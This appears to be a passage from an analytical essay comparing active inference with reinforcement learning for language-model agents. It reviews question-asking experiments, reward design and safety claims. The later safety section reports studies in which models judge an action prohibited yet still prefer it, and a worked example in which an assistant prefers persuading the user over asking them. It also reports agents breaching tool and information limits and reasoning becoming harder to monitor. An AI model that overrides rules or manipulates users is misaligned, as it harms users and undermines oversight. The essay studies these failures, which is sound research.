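Dutta and colleagues built a version of Twenty Questions to test how well language models choose questions without a controller. In this version, a program can measure uncertainty exactly. The model has to identify a hidden item in a table by asking about one listed attribute at a time. The smaller tables contain 25 or 100 places, cars or animals with yes-or-no attributes. The larger ones contain 100, 200 or 300 made-up objects with eight attributes, such as colour and shape, each with up to five possible values.

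They compared the models with an optimal player that works backwards from the end of the game. If only one candidate remains, the player needs no more questions. For any larger set of candidates C, the lowest possible expected number of questions is

$$V(C) = \min_{a}\Big(1 + \sum_{o} \frac{|C_o|}{|C|}\, V(C_o)\Big)$$

where C_o is the set that remains after answer o to question a. The program calculates this for every set that can occur in the game and stores the results.

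The optimal player doesn't always ask the most informative question first. Suppose the first question splits the eight reports evenly, but each later question can separate only one report from the rest. Finding the right report then takes 3.25 questions on average. A first question that splits the reports three to five gains slightly less information, but if it leaves better questions for later, the average can fall to 3.125. A controller that scores only its next question by expected free energy can therefore need more questions than the optimal player.

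The seven models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4. All of them steadily narrowed down the candidates, but they asked more questions than the optimal player needed. Dutta and colleagues plot this gap but don't give it as a number of questions. The largest table has 300 objects and at most five answers to each question, so no player can average fewer than about 3.7 questions. A player that never repeats a question needs at most eight, because no two objects share all eight attributes. The gap for such a player is therefore at most about 4.3 questions on this table.

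Part of the gap may come from missing information rather than poor planning. Dutta and colleagues' published prompts list the attributes but not the table, which the optimal player knows completely. A model can use general knowledge to judge that few animals lay eggs and fly, but not to judge whether colour or shape divides 300 made-up objects more evenly. If the models were given only these prompts, they could not have worked out the best question.

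Dutta and colleagues also turned off tools to measure what the models could do on their own. All seven models are now more than a year old, and a current model that can run code could store a table and compute the best question itself. Choosing what to investigate is harder when nobody supplies a list of questions. In the causal experiments by Chen and colleagues, even GPT-6 Astra passed in only 43% of cases.

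### Paying for clarification

In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o write product descriptions for a simulated user who had a particular style in mind but hadn't mentioned it. The tone could be formal or friendly, the length short or medium, and the format bullet points or a paragraph, which again makes eight equally likely possibilities. The controller could first ask about each of these once. The simulated user always answered truthfully, and the three questions used 24, 48 and 72 tokens in the order asked. A program then checked that the description had the right length and format and contained three product features word for word, but it did not check the tone.

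The researchers tuned the controller on 24 tasks and tested it on 24 others. It passed the check on nine of the test tasks, using about 219 tokens per task. Without questions, GPT-4o passed it on one, using about 112 tokens per task.

The controller scored each question by its remaining uncertainty, multiplied by a weight for its importance and divided by its cost. The weights were 1.0 for format, 0.6 for length and 0.25 for tone, and the tuned controller stopped when the best score fell below 0.01 or after two questions. Its choices follow directly from these numbers:

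| Order | Question | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Format | 1.0 / 24 = 0.042 | Ask |
| Second | Length | 0.6 / 48 = 0.0125 | Ask |
| Third | Tone | 0.25 / 72 = 0.0035 | Stop |

So the controller always asked about the two attributes that the program checked and never about the third, which the program ignored. The researchers had put this difference into the weights, so the controller did not discover it. All three attributes were equally uncertain at the start, so information gain alone gives no reason to ask about format before tone.

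The result also shows that missing information was only a small part of the problem. After two truthful answers, the controller always gave GPT-4o the correct length and format, yet 15 of the 24 descriptions still failed. These failures must have come from the writing, for example because GPT-4o missed the required length or reworded a feature. Without questions, the default style had the right length and format only about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect writer would have succeeded on only about six tasks.

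### Choosing what to say to a changing user

Unlike a user's style preferences, which stay the same during the task, a counsellor's client changes, partly because of what the counsellor says. Luo and colleagues designed their counselling agent, PUMA, for clients who change in this way. It brought more simulated clients to the preparation stage than the best rival did, and it took slightly fewer turns (12.2 against 13.1 with Qwen3-8B).

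Luo and colleagues also tested PUMA's beliefs and predictions on 133 transcripts of real counselling sessions, which avoids the problems of simulated clients. At each turn, PUMA judged whether the client was speaking in favour of change, against it or neither, and predicted the same for the client's next turn. It was correct 63.9% of the time for the current state and 53.2% for the next one. A model four times as large, given the whole history in one long prompt, scored 60.2% and 43.0%. PUMA's advantage was greater for predictions, which supports keeping an explicit model of how the client changes.

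This test did not involve choosing replies, and the evidence that expected free energy helps with that is weaker. Luo and colleagues' published prompt for this step gives the language model a list of possible replies and instructions to name the best one, considering what it still needs to learn about the client and what would move the client towards change. These considerations correspond to epistemic and pragmatic value, but the prompt contains no scores for the replies and no instruction to produce them. It is also unclear how PUMA's weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two terms would affect a choice the model makes in words.

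The same prompt includes an instruction to avoid repeating the same kind of reply. This matters a great deal because a simulated client's readiness rises mainly when the counsellor brings up something new from the client's profile, such as a particular worry, and returning to the same topic has less and less effect. In the example that Luo and colleagues describe in detail, two rival systems kept asking nearly the same question for most of 20 turns and found only three of the client's six concerns. PUMA varied its replies and reached the preparation stage in eight turns. A rival with the same instruction might have done much better, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of expected free energy.

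### Seeking information without active inference

Bayesian experimental design is a much older statistical method for choosing informative questions. Statisticians choose the experiment whose result they expect to reduce their uncertainty the most. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models without using active inference.

In their version of Twenty Questions, the language model first lists things the answer could be. It then checks each one against the user's previous answers, and the program discards those that don't fit. The remaining candidates all get the same probability. Next, the language model suggests questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each candidate. The program uses these estimates to calculate how much information each question should provide, and asks the best one.

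The calculation takes the current uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the candidate. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden person known to be male and born in the 20th century. If the question is whether the person is European, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits and would fall to 0.17 if one knew who it was, so the question gains 0.80 bits. If the question is whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the answer is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But even someone who knew that the person was Barack Obama could hardly answer, so 0.88 bits would remain and the question gains only 0.01. Several earlier methods ignored the remaining uncertainty and could waste turns on such questions.

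Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. Their method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the model for its next question. The table shows the percentage of games that GPT-4o won with each method.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks its own questions | 45 | 45 | 34 |
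| The same, with reasoning before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| The program picks the question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| The full method, but the model judges which question is most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| The full method, but without discarding candidates that contradict earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The fourth row is a reason for caution about designs like PUMA, where the language model weighs the options in words. GPT-4o produced candidates and questions by the same method as in the full version, but it scored between 22 and 36 points lower when it judged for itself which question was most informative. The fifth row fits the evidence that language models don't reliably update their beliefs from a prompt. Without the check against earlier answers, GPT-4o often considered candidates that those answers had already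 ruled out, and the calculation could not make up for this.

The method helped less with a vaguer goal than it did in Twenty Questions. In a second test, it could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films before recommending ten. Its recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a model that chose its own questions, and the advantage was clearest when a different kind of language model played the user. GPT-4o and the other models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may choose better questions without help.

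### What expected free energy adds

BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, maximizes the same quantity that active inference calls epistemic value, so active inference offers no better way to choose between questions when the agent's only goal is to learn. But BED-LLM asks a fixed number of questions and never compares asking another with acting on what it already knows. Expected free energy also includes pragmatic value and scores questions and final actions on the same scale, so the agent can stop asking as soon as another question is no longer worthwhile.

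This comparison does not require active inference. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) tests it in a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain who sees only part of the board can fire a shot or ask a question, and a partner who sees the whole board answers. Compared with 42 human players, language models struggled to ask informative questions and choose good shots. The paper presents sampling methods based on Bayesian experimental design to improve the models. Dutta and colleagues' second rule, which compares expected losses, also comes from ordinary decision theory.

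Unlike these methods, expected free energy gives credit for information even when it cannot improve any decision. This can help an agent that doesn't look far ahead, as with the eight reports, but it can also lead to pointless questions. Take the original assistant, with its 90% reliable replies and the same preferences, but suppose the two versions of the report differ only in font and the user is happy with either. Asking about the font and then delivering scores 1.715 − 0.368 + 0.223 = 1.570 nats, while delivering at once and then waiting scores 0.223 + 1.715 = 1.938. The assistant picks the plan with the lower score, so it asks. Both plans have the same expected cost, so the entire difference comes from information about a choice that doesn't matter. The assistant would still ask if the question irritated the user, as long as the penalty for this stayed below 0.368 nats.

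A designer can prevent this by leaving the font out of the hidden states, but must then decide in advance which information matters, much as Dutta and colleagues did with their weights for format, length and tone. In a personal assistant, some of the extra information could also be private. Dutta and colleagues warn that a system that asks efficient questions could profile its users. They suggest subtracting from the score any information gained about sensitive matters, which again requires someone to list what is sensitive.

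In principle, expected free energy needs no separate weight for information, because it measures both information and preferences in nats, but designers still add weights. PUMA uses 0.4 and 0.6, and Dutta and colleagues use λ. Even without such weights, designers set the balance between curiosity and caution when they choose the scale of the preferences. If a designer makes failure a thousand times less probable in the preference distribution C, its penalty rises by 6.9 nats, while a yes-or-no question is still worth at most 0.693 nats of information.

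A third experiment by Dutta and colleagues compares scoring rules most directly. A controller had to find the best of six system prompts for answering science questions, and it chose one prompt to try on each of 400 practice questions. One rule scored prompts by how much information they were likely to give about which prompt was best, and another by the immediate improvement they were likely to bring in the best estimated accuracy. A third rule, which the researchers call expected free energy, combined the two. The researchers also tested taking the prompts in turn and Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each prompt with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

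The rule that sought immediate improvement concentrated on a few prompts early and hardly tested the others. The information rule and the combined rule often learned fastest at the start, but the researchers don't claim that the combined rule ended up with a better prompt than the simpler methods. They also set the combined rule to start with information alone and steadily reduce that weight to 10%. The standard formula needs no such schedule, because the expected information gain shrinks as the agent learns. The experiment therefore supports exploring before settling on a prompt, but it doesn't test whether using expected free energy would end exploration at the right time.

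## Does active inference remove the need for a reward function?

An agent that minimizes expected free energy needs preferences as well as curiosity. In reinforcement learning, a reward function fills the role of preferences by giving each outcome a number for the agent to maximize. Wen argues in *The Missing Reward* that designing reward functions by hand is holding AI back, and that active inference can replace them with an internal objective of minimizing free energy. But the formula for expected free energy includes the agent's prior preferences, C, and minimizing free energy doesn't determine what C should contain.

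### The grounded-agency gap

According to Wen, most current AI systems can't create, revise and pursue objectives on their own as circumstances change. Wen calls this the grounded-agency gap. To close it, an agent would have to perceive its situation, revise its goals as its users' needs change, and operate safely without constant human intervention.

Wen thinks reward design can't achieve this because engineers would have to foresee everything that could go wrong. If they reward a laboratory robot for speed, it may splash a corrosive chemical. If they then penalize spills, it may still overheat the enzymes. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, needed far less guidance, but only because the rules of a game define success exactly. Few real tasks have such rules, and people's preferences change over time.

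Wen mainly criticizes *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on signals from the environment instead of human judgments. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) explains that such an agent would adjust its reward function as its user's goals change, adding some measurements and dropping others.

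Wen objects that the bottleneck would only move from collecting data to designing rewards, which people would still have to do. *Experience Is More Than Reward* criticizes Silver and Sutton for not explaining which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents will gain superhuman abilities from experience, but doesn't think the two researchers have a workable plan for steering what those agents want.

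Wen acknowledges that Silver and Sutton's proposal resembles active inference, but argues that their agents need guidance from people to adapt their rewards, whereas an active inference agent would do this internally. Yet Wen also suggests that people should set C to match users' intentions. People who do this are still specifying what the agent should aim for. If the agent forms C by itself instead, nothing ensures that its aims will match those of its users.

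The gap is also narrower in late 2026 than Wen described. GPT-6 Astra inferred the goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them, but its training and instructions supplied the preference for reaching those goals.

### Preferences are rewards on a logarithmic scale

Since pragmatic value averages the log probabilities in C, it is simply expected reward if one defines the reward for an outcome as r(o) = ln C(o). One can also turn any list of rewards into preferences:

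$$C(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')}}$$

Suppose a designer gives the report-delivering assistant a reward of 3.69 for success, 2.20 for a neutral step and 0 for failure. The exponentials of these rewards are 40, 9 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 50, gives preferences of 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02, the same C that the assistant already had.

A reward-maximizing planner with these numbers also asks the user which version to deliver. Without the epistemic terms, asking first has an expected loss of 2.31 nats, compared with 3.78 for guessing which version to deliver. The planner has to track its belief about the user's wish and look two steps ahead, but it doesn't need a separate reward for information.

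Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying C amounts to designing a reward function. They note that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do. They also note that researchers who test these agents in standard reinforcement learning environments often treat the environment's reward as a preferred observation. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that active inference needs no explicit reward function, but its model includes a distribution over preferred future observations, which serves the same purpose.

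How a designer fills in C affects an agent's behaviour, just as the design of a reward function does. Torresan and colleagues tested this with agents crossing a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. When the agents had a separate, sharply defined goal for every step, all ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. When they had only the final destination, their success rate fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. But these agents found all six routes to the corner, so they might cope better if one became blocked. Engineers who design rewards face the same trade-off between guiding an agent step by step and letting it explore.

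### Preferences in words and preferences from experience

Writing C in ordinary language, as in Wen's design, is easier than filling in an array, but the agent still has to decide how much weight to give each instruction. Suppose the user writes, "Please don't send the wrong version", and the assistant's task ends as soon as it delivers. If a language model converts this to a failure probability of 0.02, guessing scores 1.374 and asking first scores 1.614 (lower is better), so the assistant guesses. If it converts the sentence to 0.002 and adds the difference to the probability of success, guessing scores 2.515 and asking scores 1.824, so the assistant asks. Both numbers are reasonable readings of the sentence.

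When C is written in words, the language model, rather than the developer, in effect designs the reward in detail, so the result depends on how well the model understands the instruction. This may save a lot of work, but reinforcement learning can save the same work similarly, since developers already train reward models to judge a language model's responses.

An agent can also learn C from its own experience. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a simulated frozen lake, a nine-square grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. The agents started with no preferences and learned to prefer whatever they encountered often. Some kept finding the Frisbee and learned to seek it, while others kept falling into the hole and learned to prefer that. In a version where the agents also learned about the lake, they explored at first,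 but after five attempts they went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because in their view an active inference agent succeeds if it keeps behaving consistently, whatever an observer thinks of its behavior. Their agent is the closest thing to one that forms its own objectives, but that is not enough for Wen's purposes. A laboratory robot that had spilled chemicals often enough could learn to prefer spills. To prevent this, someone would have to restrict what the robot may come to prefer, which again means specifying goals.

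### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers also treat the choice of actions as inference, in an approach called control as inference. In the report example, the 0.8 in C is the probability the agent's model assigns to success. In control as inference, it would be the probability that a step ending in success counts as "optimal". The agent assumes that all its steps will be optimal and infers which actions would make this likely.

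*On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) found, in Dutta and colleagues' summary, that the two frameworks differ mainly in how they encode goals. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of what will happen and then conditions on success, whereas active inference biases the model itself towards desired outcomes (Millidge, 2021, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*). Their objectives also differ, most importantly because active inference adds a term for information gain. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) started from optimal control with incomplete observations and arrived at a formulation equivalent to active inference.

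*A Retrospective on Active Inference* (Millidge, 2024) distinguishes between using active inference to describe how agents such as brains choose actions and using it to build agents. According to Dutta and colleagues, the retrospective again identifies how goals are encoded as the main difference between active inference and control as inference, but credits expected free energy with drawing attention to information and exploration. Describing an animal's needs as expectations may well be useful in neuroscience, but it doesn't reduce the number of goals an engineer has to specify.

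Even the information term is partly a design choice. Millidge and others proposed a different way to extend free energy to future observations. Sajid and colleagues say that agents using it don't seek information, and they keep the usual formula because they want to model curious agents. *Deconstructing deep active inference* describes the right form of epistemic value as an open question for agents built from neural networks.

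Kenny shows that the standard derivation of expected free energy relies on two approximations that together imply future observations carry no information about hidden states. The expected information gain would then be zero, yet the derivation ends with a formula that rewards it. Kenny therefore drops expected free energy and picks the policy whose predicted distribution of states has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from a preferred distribution. Minimizing this kind of divergence tends to favour informative actions but doesn't guarantee them. The preferred distribution still has to come from outside the agent, either prescribed by a designer or learned from training data chosen to produce it.

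### What the simulations compared

Sajid and colleagues also compared active inference with reinforcement learning on the frozen lake. The reinforcement learning agents used either Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly, or a Bayesian method that learned a model of the lake and used it to plan. Each agent had 500 episodes, and reaching the Frisbee scored 100 points. The Frisbee and the hole stayed where they were in one test and swapped places five times in another.

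| Agent | Average score, fixed positions | Average score, swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent recovered from each swap after a single episode, while the reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes to recover from the first. But its model included a hidden state that represented which of the two layouts was in force. After a swap, it only had to infer that the layout had changed, while the others had to unlearn the old layout. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with a similar hidden state might do as well. The test therefore demonstrates the value of a good model more than that of a different objective.

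They then gave the agents matching rewards and preferences, and kept the Frisbee and the hole in fixed positions. With a reward for the Frisbee and a penalty for the hole, active inference scored 99.5 and Bayesian reinforcement learning 99.8. With only the penalty, both scored zero, despite the active inference agent's curiosity, because they avoided both squares where the hole might be until time ran out.

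With no rewards or preferences, the active inference agent scored 44, the Bayesian agent 40 and the Q-learning agent zero. The first two kept exploring and sometimes came across the Frisbee. As Sajid and colleagues emphasize, active inference gives an agent a reason to explore when there is nothing to gain. But exploring the lake is useful to a person only if they want to know about the lake or will later want the Frisbee.

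### When the information term changes the choice

The epistemic term can matter a great deal when an agent doesn't look far ahead. If the report assistant scored only its next step and ignored the information it could gain, asking and waiting would both score 1.715 nats, so it would have no reason to ask. The epistemic term lowers the score for asking to 1.347 nats, which breaks the tie in favour of asking.

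It can also help an agent that doesn't yet know how its world works. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, tested agents on two grids where they had to learn the A and B arrays while planning. Only an agent that explored to improve its model could find the safe route. The planner using expected free energy reached the goal in every episode. Similar planners without the full set of information terms stopped improving or took a risky route, and removing terms one by one confirmed that the value of learning the arrays explained the difference. Waldeck designed the tasks to require exploration, so the results show that this term can be decisive but not how often it is. Dutta and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can also include a bonus for information.

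However, the term can also reward useless information, as when the assistant asks about a font the user doesn't care about. It can even make the agent prefer an unreliable method. Suppose the assistant knows which version of the report the user wants and can either deliver it with certainty or hand the job to a faulty program that succeeds 80% of the time, does nothing 18% of the time and delivers the wrong version 2% of the time. A reward-maximizing planner delivers the report itself.

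For the active inference agent, delivering the report itself scores 0.223. Using the program has an expected cost of 0.565, but the agent can't predict what the program will do, so seeing the result also provides 0.565 nats of information. These cancel to give a score of zero, and because lower scores are better, the agent prefers the faulty program. The program's results occur in exactly the proportions given by C, and expected free energy is lower when outcomes match C in this way. More generally, according to Sajid and colleagues, a reward maximizer tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent tries to experience outcomes in proportion to its preferences.

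Torresan and colleagues found a related problem in their grid, where some agents rated routes they had hardly tried above routes that led to the goal. Uncertainty made a bad route look better because an uncertain prediction was closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong square.

Sharper preferences can prevent this. If the designer doubles the three rewards behind C, the preferences become about 0.951, 0.048 and 0.0006. Delivering the report directly then scores 0.050 and using the program scores 0.169, so the agent delivers it directly. Doubling every reward never changes what a reward maximizer does, but the designer of an active inference agent has to choose the size of the rewards as well as their proportions.

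### The best case for Wen's proposal

Wen's proposal is more convincing as an argument for keeping beliefs and preferences separate and explicit. If the assistant delivers the wrong version, a person can check whether it misjudged what the user wanted or set the penalty for failure too low. In a network trained to maximize reward, beliefs and preferences are usually both spread through the weights.

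Preferences in C are also easy to change. When the designer lowers the failure probability in C from 0.02 to 0.002, the assistant's next plan reflects the change without retraining. Developers who build a reward into a network's weights would normally have to retrain it. Current language models follow new instructions immediately, but the instructions don't come with a number for how strongly the model will weigh them.

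The assistant can also adapt when a user changes their mind, without any change to C. It prefers success whichever version the user wants, and it treats the user's wish as a hidden state. Suppose it is 90% sure that the user wants the short version, with a 5% chance that the wish will switch before the next step. Its confidence in the short version then falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, and new evidence can lower it further. This closes part of the grounded-agency gap, because the agent revises its immediate goal as the user's needs change. Someone still has to decide what counts as success and which observations indicate it.

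A reinforcement learning planner with an explicit model could have all these advantages too. It could track beliefs, accept a new reward function and treat the user's wish as hidden. Active inference mainly adds a standard way to combine these parts with a value for information. That may be a good reason to use it, but it doesn't remove the need to design a reward.

### Would it save energy?

Wen also argues that thermodynamics may make active inference necessary for sustainable AI. Reinforcement learning, Wen says, wastes energy on trial and error and on retraining when the reward turns out to be wrong. An active inference agent could rehearse actions in its model, look for informative experiences and update its beliefs in small steps. Wen estimates that cutting the energy for retraining next-generation models by 5% could save tens of gigawatt-hours, but gives no measurements showing that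 active inference would achieve this. Wen calls for experiments that record the energy used per decision.

Wen notes that variational free energy is not physical energy. Landauer's principle does set a minimum on the physical energy needed to erase information, but at room temperature the minimum for the 0.368 nats that the assistant gains by asking is only about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If one call to a language model uses 100 joules, it uses more than 10²² times that minimum. A free energy reduction of a fraction of a nat is therefore almost useless for estimating how much electricity the assistant uses.

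Wen suggests that expected free energy gives each action an implicit energy budget, but the formula has no term for the energy used to compute it. A designer can include a penalty for an action in C, or subtract it separately as Dutta and colleagues do, but a reward function can include such penalties too.

Planning could even use more energy. Waldeck notes that the computation needed to compare every policy grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible actions at each of four steps, there are 625 policies. If a hybrid agent used a language model to predict each step, it would need 780 calls (5 + 25 + 125 + 625), even if every action had only one possible result. A network trained by reinforcement learning might choose its next action in a single call. Waldeck's method avoids listing every policy, and Kenny describes a model of action sequences for which the search grows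 only linearly, but neither result shows how much energy a hybrid with a large language model would use.

Savings are most plausible where real-world trials are expensive and a good model can replace many of them. On the fixed frozen lake, active inference learned the task in fewer than ten episodes, but so did Bayesian reinforcement learning, which suggests that the saving came from having a model. A fair test would give both methods the same language model and tasks, then compare the total energy each used, including training, planning and failed attempts, to reach a given success rate.

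## The claim that such agents would be safer

An agent whose goals people must still specify could be safer than others if people can read and correct those goals and limit how far the agent goes to achieve them. Wen argues that a hybrid agent would allow all this by design. In Wen's view, other developers train a network first and then study its behaviour to infer its goals, so they may discover a problem only after the network has done harm.

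Wen makes five claims about such an agent:

- It keeps its beliefs separate from its preferences and writes both in plain language.
- It avoids surprise, which makes it cautious.
- It is open to correction.
- It limits its own effort.
- A hierarchy of Markov blankets contains its errors.

Wen tests none of these claims, so the most relevant experiments come from researchers who studied ordinary language model agents.

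### Do written beliefs control what the agent does?

If the laboratory assistant writes down that a solution is acidic and that its goal is to keep corrosive chemicals off the bench, a person can correct either sentence before the assistant acts. Wen compares this with teaching a card-sorting task, which takes monkeys about a year of training with rewards but which people understand after a brief explanation. Wen thinks reinforcement learning trains AI systems the way the monkeys are trained, and that language would let people tell an agent directly what they want.

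This works only if the written beliefs determine what the agent does. Wilson and colleagues' definition of agency includes a similar requirement, that one can trace an action causally to the agent's internal states. An agent with numerical arrays meets this requirement because a program calculates each plan's score from the arrays. If someone changes the report assistant's 90–10 belief, anyone can work out how its plan will change. In Wen's agent, a language model instead reads the beliefs it has written and reasons its way to a choice, which might not follow from those beliefs.

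*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on their own safety judgments. The study placed three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters in a simulated workplace with rules about code, data and access. In one version of each scenario, the model judged whether to allow or block an action, and in the other it chose between that action and alternatives. In the main tests, the action was technically possible but against the rules. The researchers inferred the model's preference from the probabilities it gave to the options.

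The models often judged correctly that the action should be blocked but preferred it anyway. This happened in 16 of 60 test scenarios with Qwen3-32B, 35 with Mistral Small 3.2 and all 60 with Gemma 3 27B.

The models still kept some track of the rules when choosing. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect whether an action was permitted from a model's internal activity while judging, then applied it unchanged to the activity while choosing. Given one permitted and one prohibited case, the classifier ranked them correctly 88% of the time for Qwen, 84% for Gemma and 76% for Mistral, at the best layer of each network.

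The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to push its judgment towards "block". This changed the judgment strongly but barely changed the preference for the action. The effect on the preference was only 1% to 4% of the effect of an equally large alteration designed to change the choice itself. A model can therefore represent and report that an action is prohibited while something else determines its choice.

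One result is more favourable to Wen. When the researchers wrote a "block" judgment into the prompt instead of an "allow" judgment, all three models' preferences moved strongly towards the permitted alternatives. They also replaced Mistral's internal state just before its judgment with the state from a matching scenario under the opposite rule. This flipped the written judgment in ten of 120 cases, and in those cases the later preference moved strongly too. In the other cases the preference hardly moved. Wen's agents also receive beliefs and preferences as text, so the text would probably influence them. But the study measured how far preferences moved, not how many choices changed, and the models chose without reasoning first.

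Wen sees this danger in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, because the model might learn to give answers that sound safe without behaving accordingly. Wen believes that active inference offers stronger guarantees because it rests on variational mathematics. But that mathematics only guarantees that free energy is never lower than surprise, and it applies to an agent that actually calculates free energy. A language model that discusses complexity and accuracy in words may not be calculating either, and the laboratory assistant's figures do not follow from Wen's own definitions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found, in tests reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor frontier models.

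A designer could get a stronger guarantee by having the language model fill in arrays and a program choose the plan. The stated preferences would then determine the choice. But the language model could still supply wrong probabilities or depart from the plan when carrying it out.

### Avoiding surprise by controlling people

Wen describes the drive to minimize surprise as a natural form of risk aversion. When something unexpected happens, the agent tries to explain it before continuing. For example, the laboratory assistant measures the pH when its indicator turns yellow. Wen contrasts this with agents that maximize reward, which may exploit loopholes in the reward or explore dangerously.

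But an agent can also avoid surprise by making the world more predictable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prediction error alone could produce a drive to do this. That is doubtful for pretraining, but the concern is more serious for a hybrid agent, which chooses its actions for their later effects.

Suppose the report assistant can always talk the user into wanting the short version. Persuading takes one step, as asking does, and the assistant then delivers the short version. The assistant gains no information from persuading because it already knows what the user will want. The table compares this plan with asking as the designer makes failure less and less acceptable, each time adding the difference to the probability of success. Scores are in nats, and lower is better.

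| Failure probability in C | Ask, then deliver | Persuade, then deliver | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.614 | 1.938 | Ask |
| 0.002 | 1.824 | 1.916 | Ask |
| 0.0002 | 2.052 | 1.914 | Persuade |

The designer raises the penalty for failure to make the assistant more careful, but a high enough penalty makes it manipulative. The user's reply is only 90% reliable, so asking leaves a 10% chance of failure, while persuading leaves none. With a high enough penalty, removing that risk outweighs the 0.693 nats of information from asking.

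Active inference offers some protection here. A planner with the same preferences that placed no value on information would persuade the user in all three cases. However, the value of learning which of two versions the user wants is at most 0.693 nats, while the penalty for failure can grow without limit.

The designer could also add a preference to C against persuading users, but would first have to recognize manipulation as a hazard.

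### When forecasts make agents safer

A cautious agent also has to foresee the harm it might cause. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasts by language models help with this. The agents in the study did not use active inference, but they relied on a language model to predict the results of actions, which hybrid agents also need.

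Each agent ran in three setups. In the first, it acted without forecasts. In the second, it could request a predictor's forecast for an action but was free to ignore it. In the third, the predictor checked actions before the agent carried them out, and a gate sent risky ones back for revision. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

The agents did digital office work and simulated household tasks. For the office work, one score from 0 to 100 measured how well they respected limits on tools, resources and information, and another measured how much of the task they completed. For the household tasks, the researchers counted how many an agent completed and how many it was confirmed to have completed safely. The table shows each result without forecasts, then with the gate.

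| Model | Office: safety score | Office: completion score | Household: completed safely (%) | Household: completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 | 77.6 → 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 | 96.2 → 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 | 98.7 → 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 | 97.5 → 94.0 |

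In the office, the gate improved safety for all four models, but GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra completed noticeably less of their work. In the household, only Gemini became safer. The gate also raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per office task and from about 45,000 to 141,000 per household task.

Optional forecasts helped much less. In office tasks, they lowered Qwen's safety score by 3.4 points and GLM's by 1.9, and raised Gemini's by 0.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra's by 2.6. The agents consulted the predictor in only 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. After consulting it in office tasks, they changed their proposed action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%.

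Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the household, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of safe completion fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when the predictor was available, although the model never consulted it. Either having the option changed the model's behaviour, or differences of about five points can arise by chance. The two largest changes in the household, Gemini's gain of 12.6 points and GLM's loss of 7.1, are therefore the most informative.

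The trade-off remained with a different predictor. The gate raised the safety score for Qwen's office work by 2.7 points when Gemini checked it and by 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, and completion again fell slightly.

### How reliable the forecasts were, and how agents used them

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recordings of agents at work. They were often highly accurate but missed many of the risks. This can easily happen when most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a predictor catches only 3 of those, with no false alarms, it is 93% accurate but misses 70% of the risks.

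Several predictors missed a larger share of risks when forecasting beyond the next action. Office forecasts covered up to six actions and household forecasts up to three. But the test was harder in one respect than an active inference planner's task, because the predictor was given only the next action and had to predict what the agent would do afterwards. An active inference planner scores a fixed sequence of actions, so it only has to predict their consequences.

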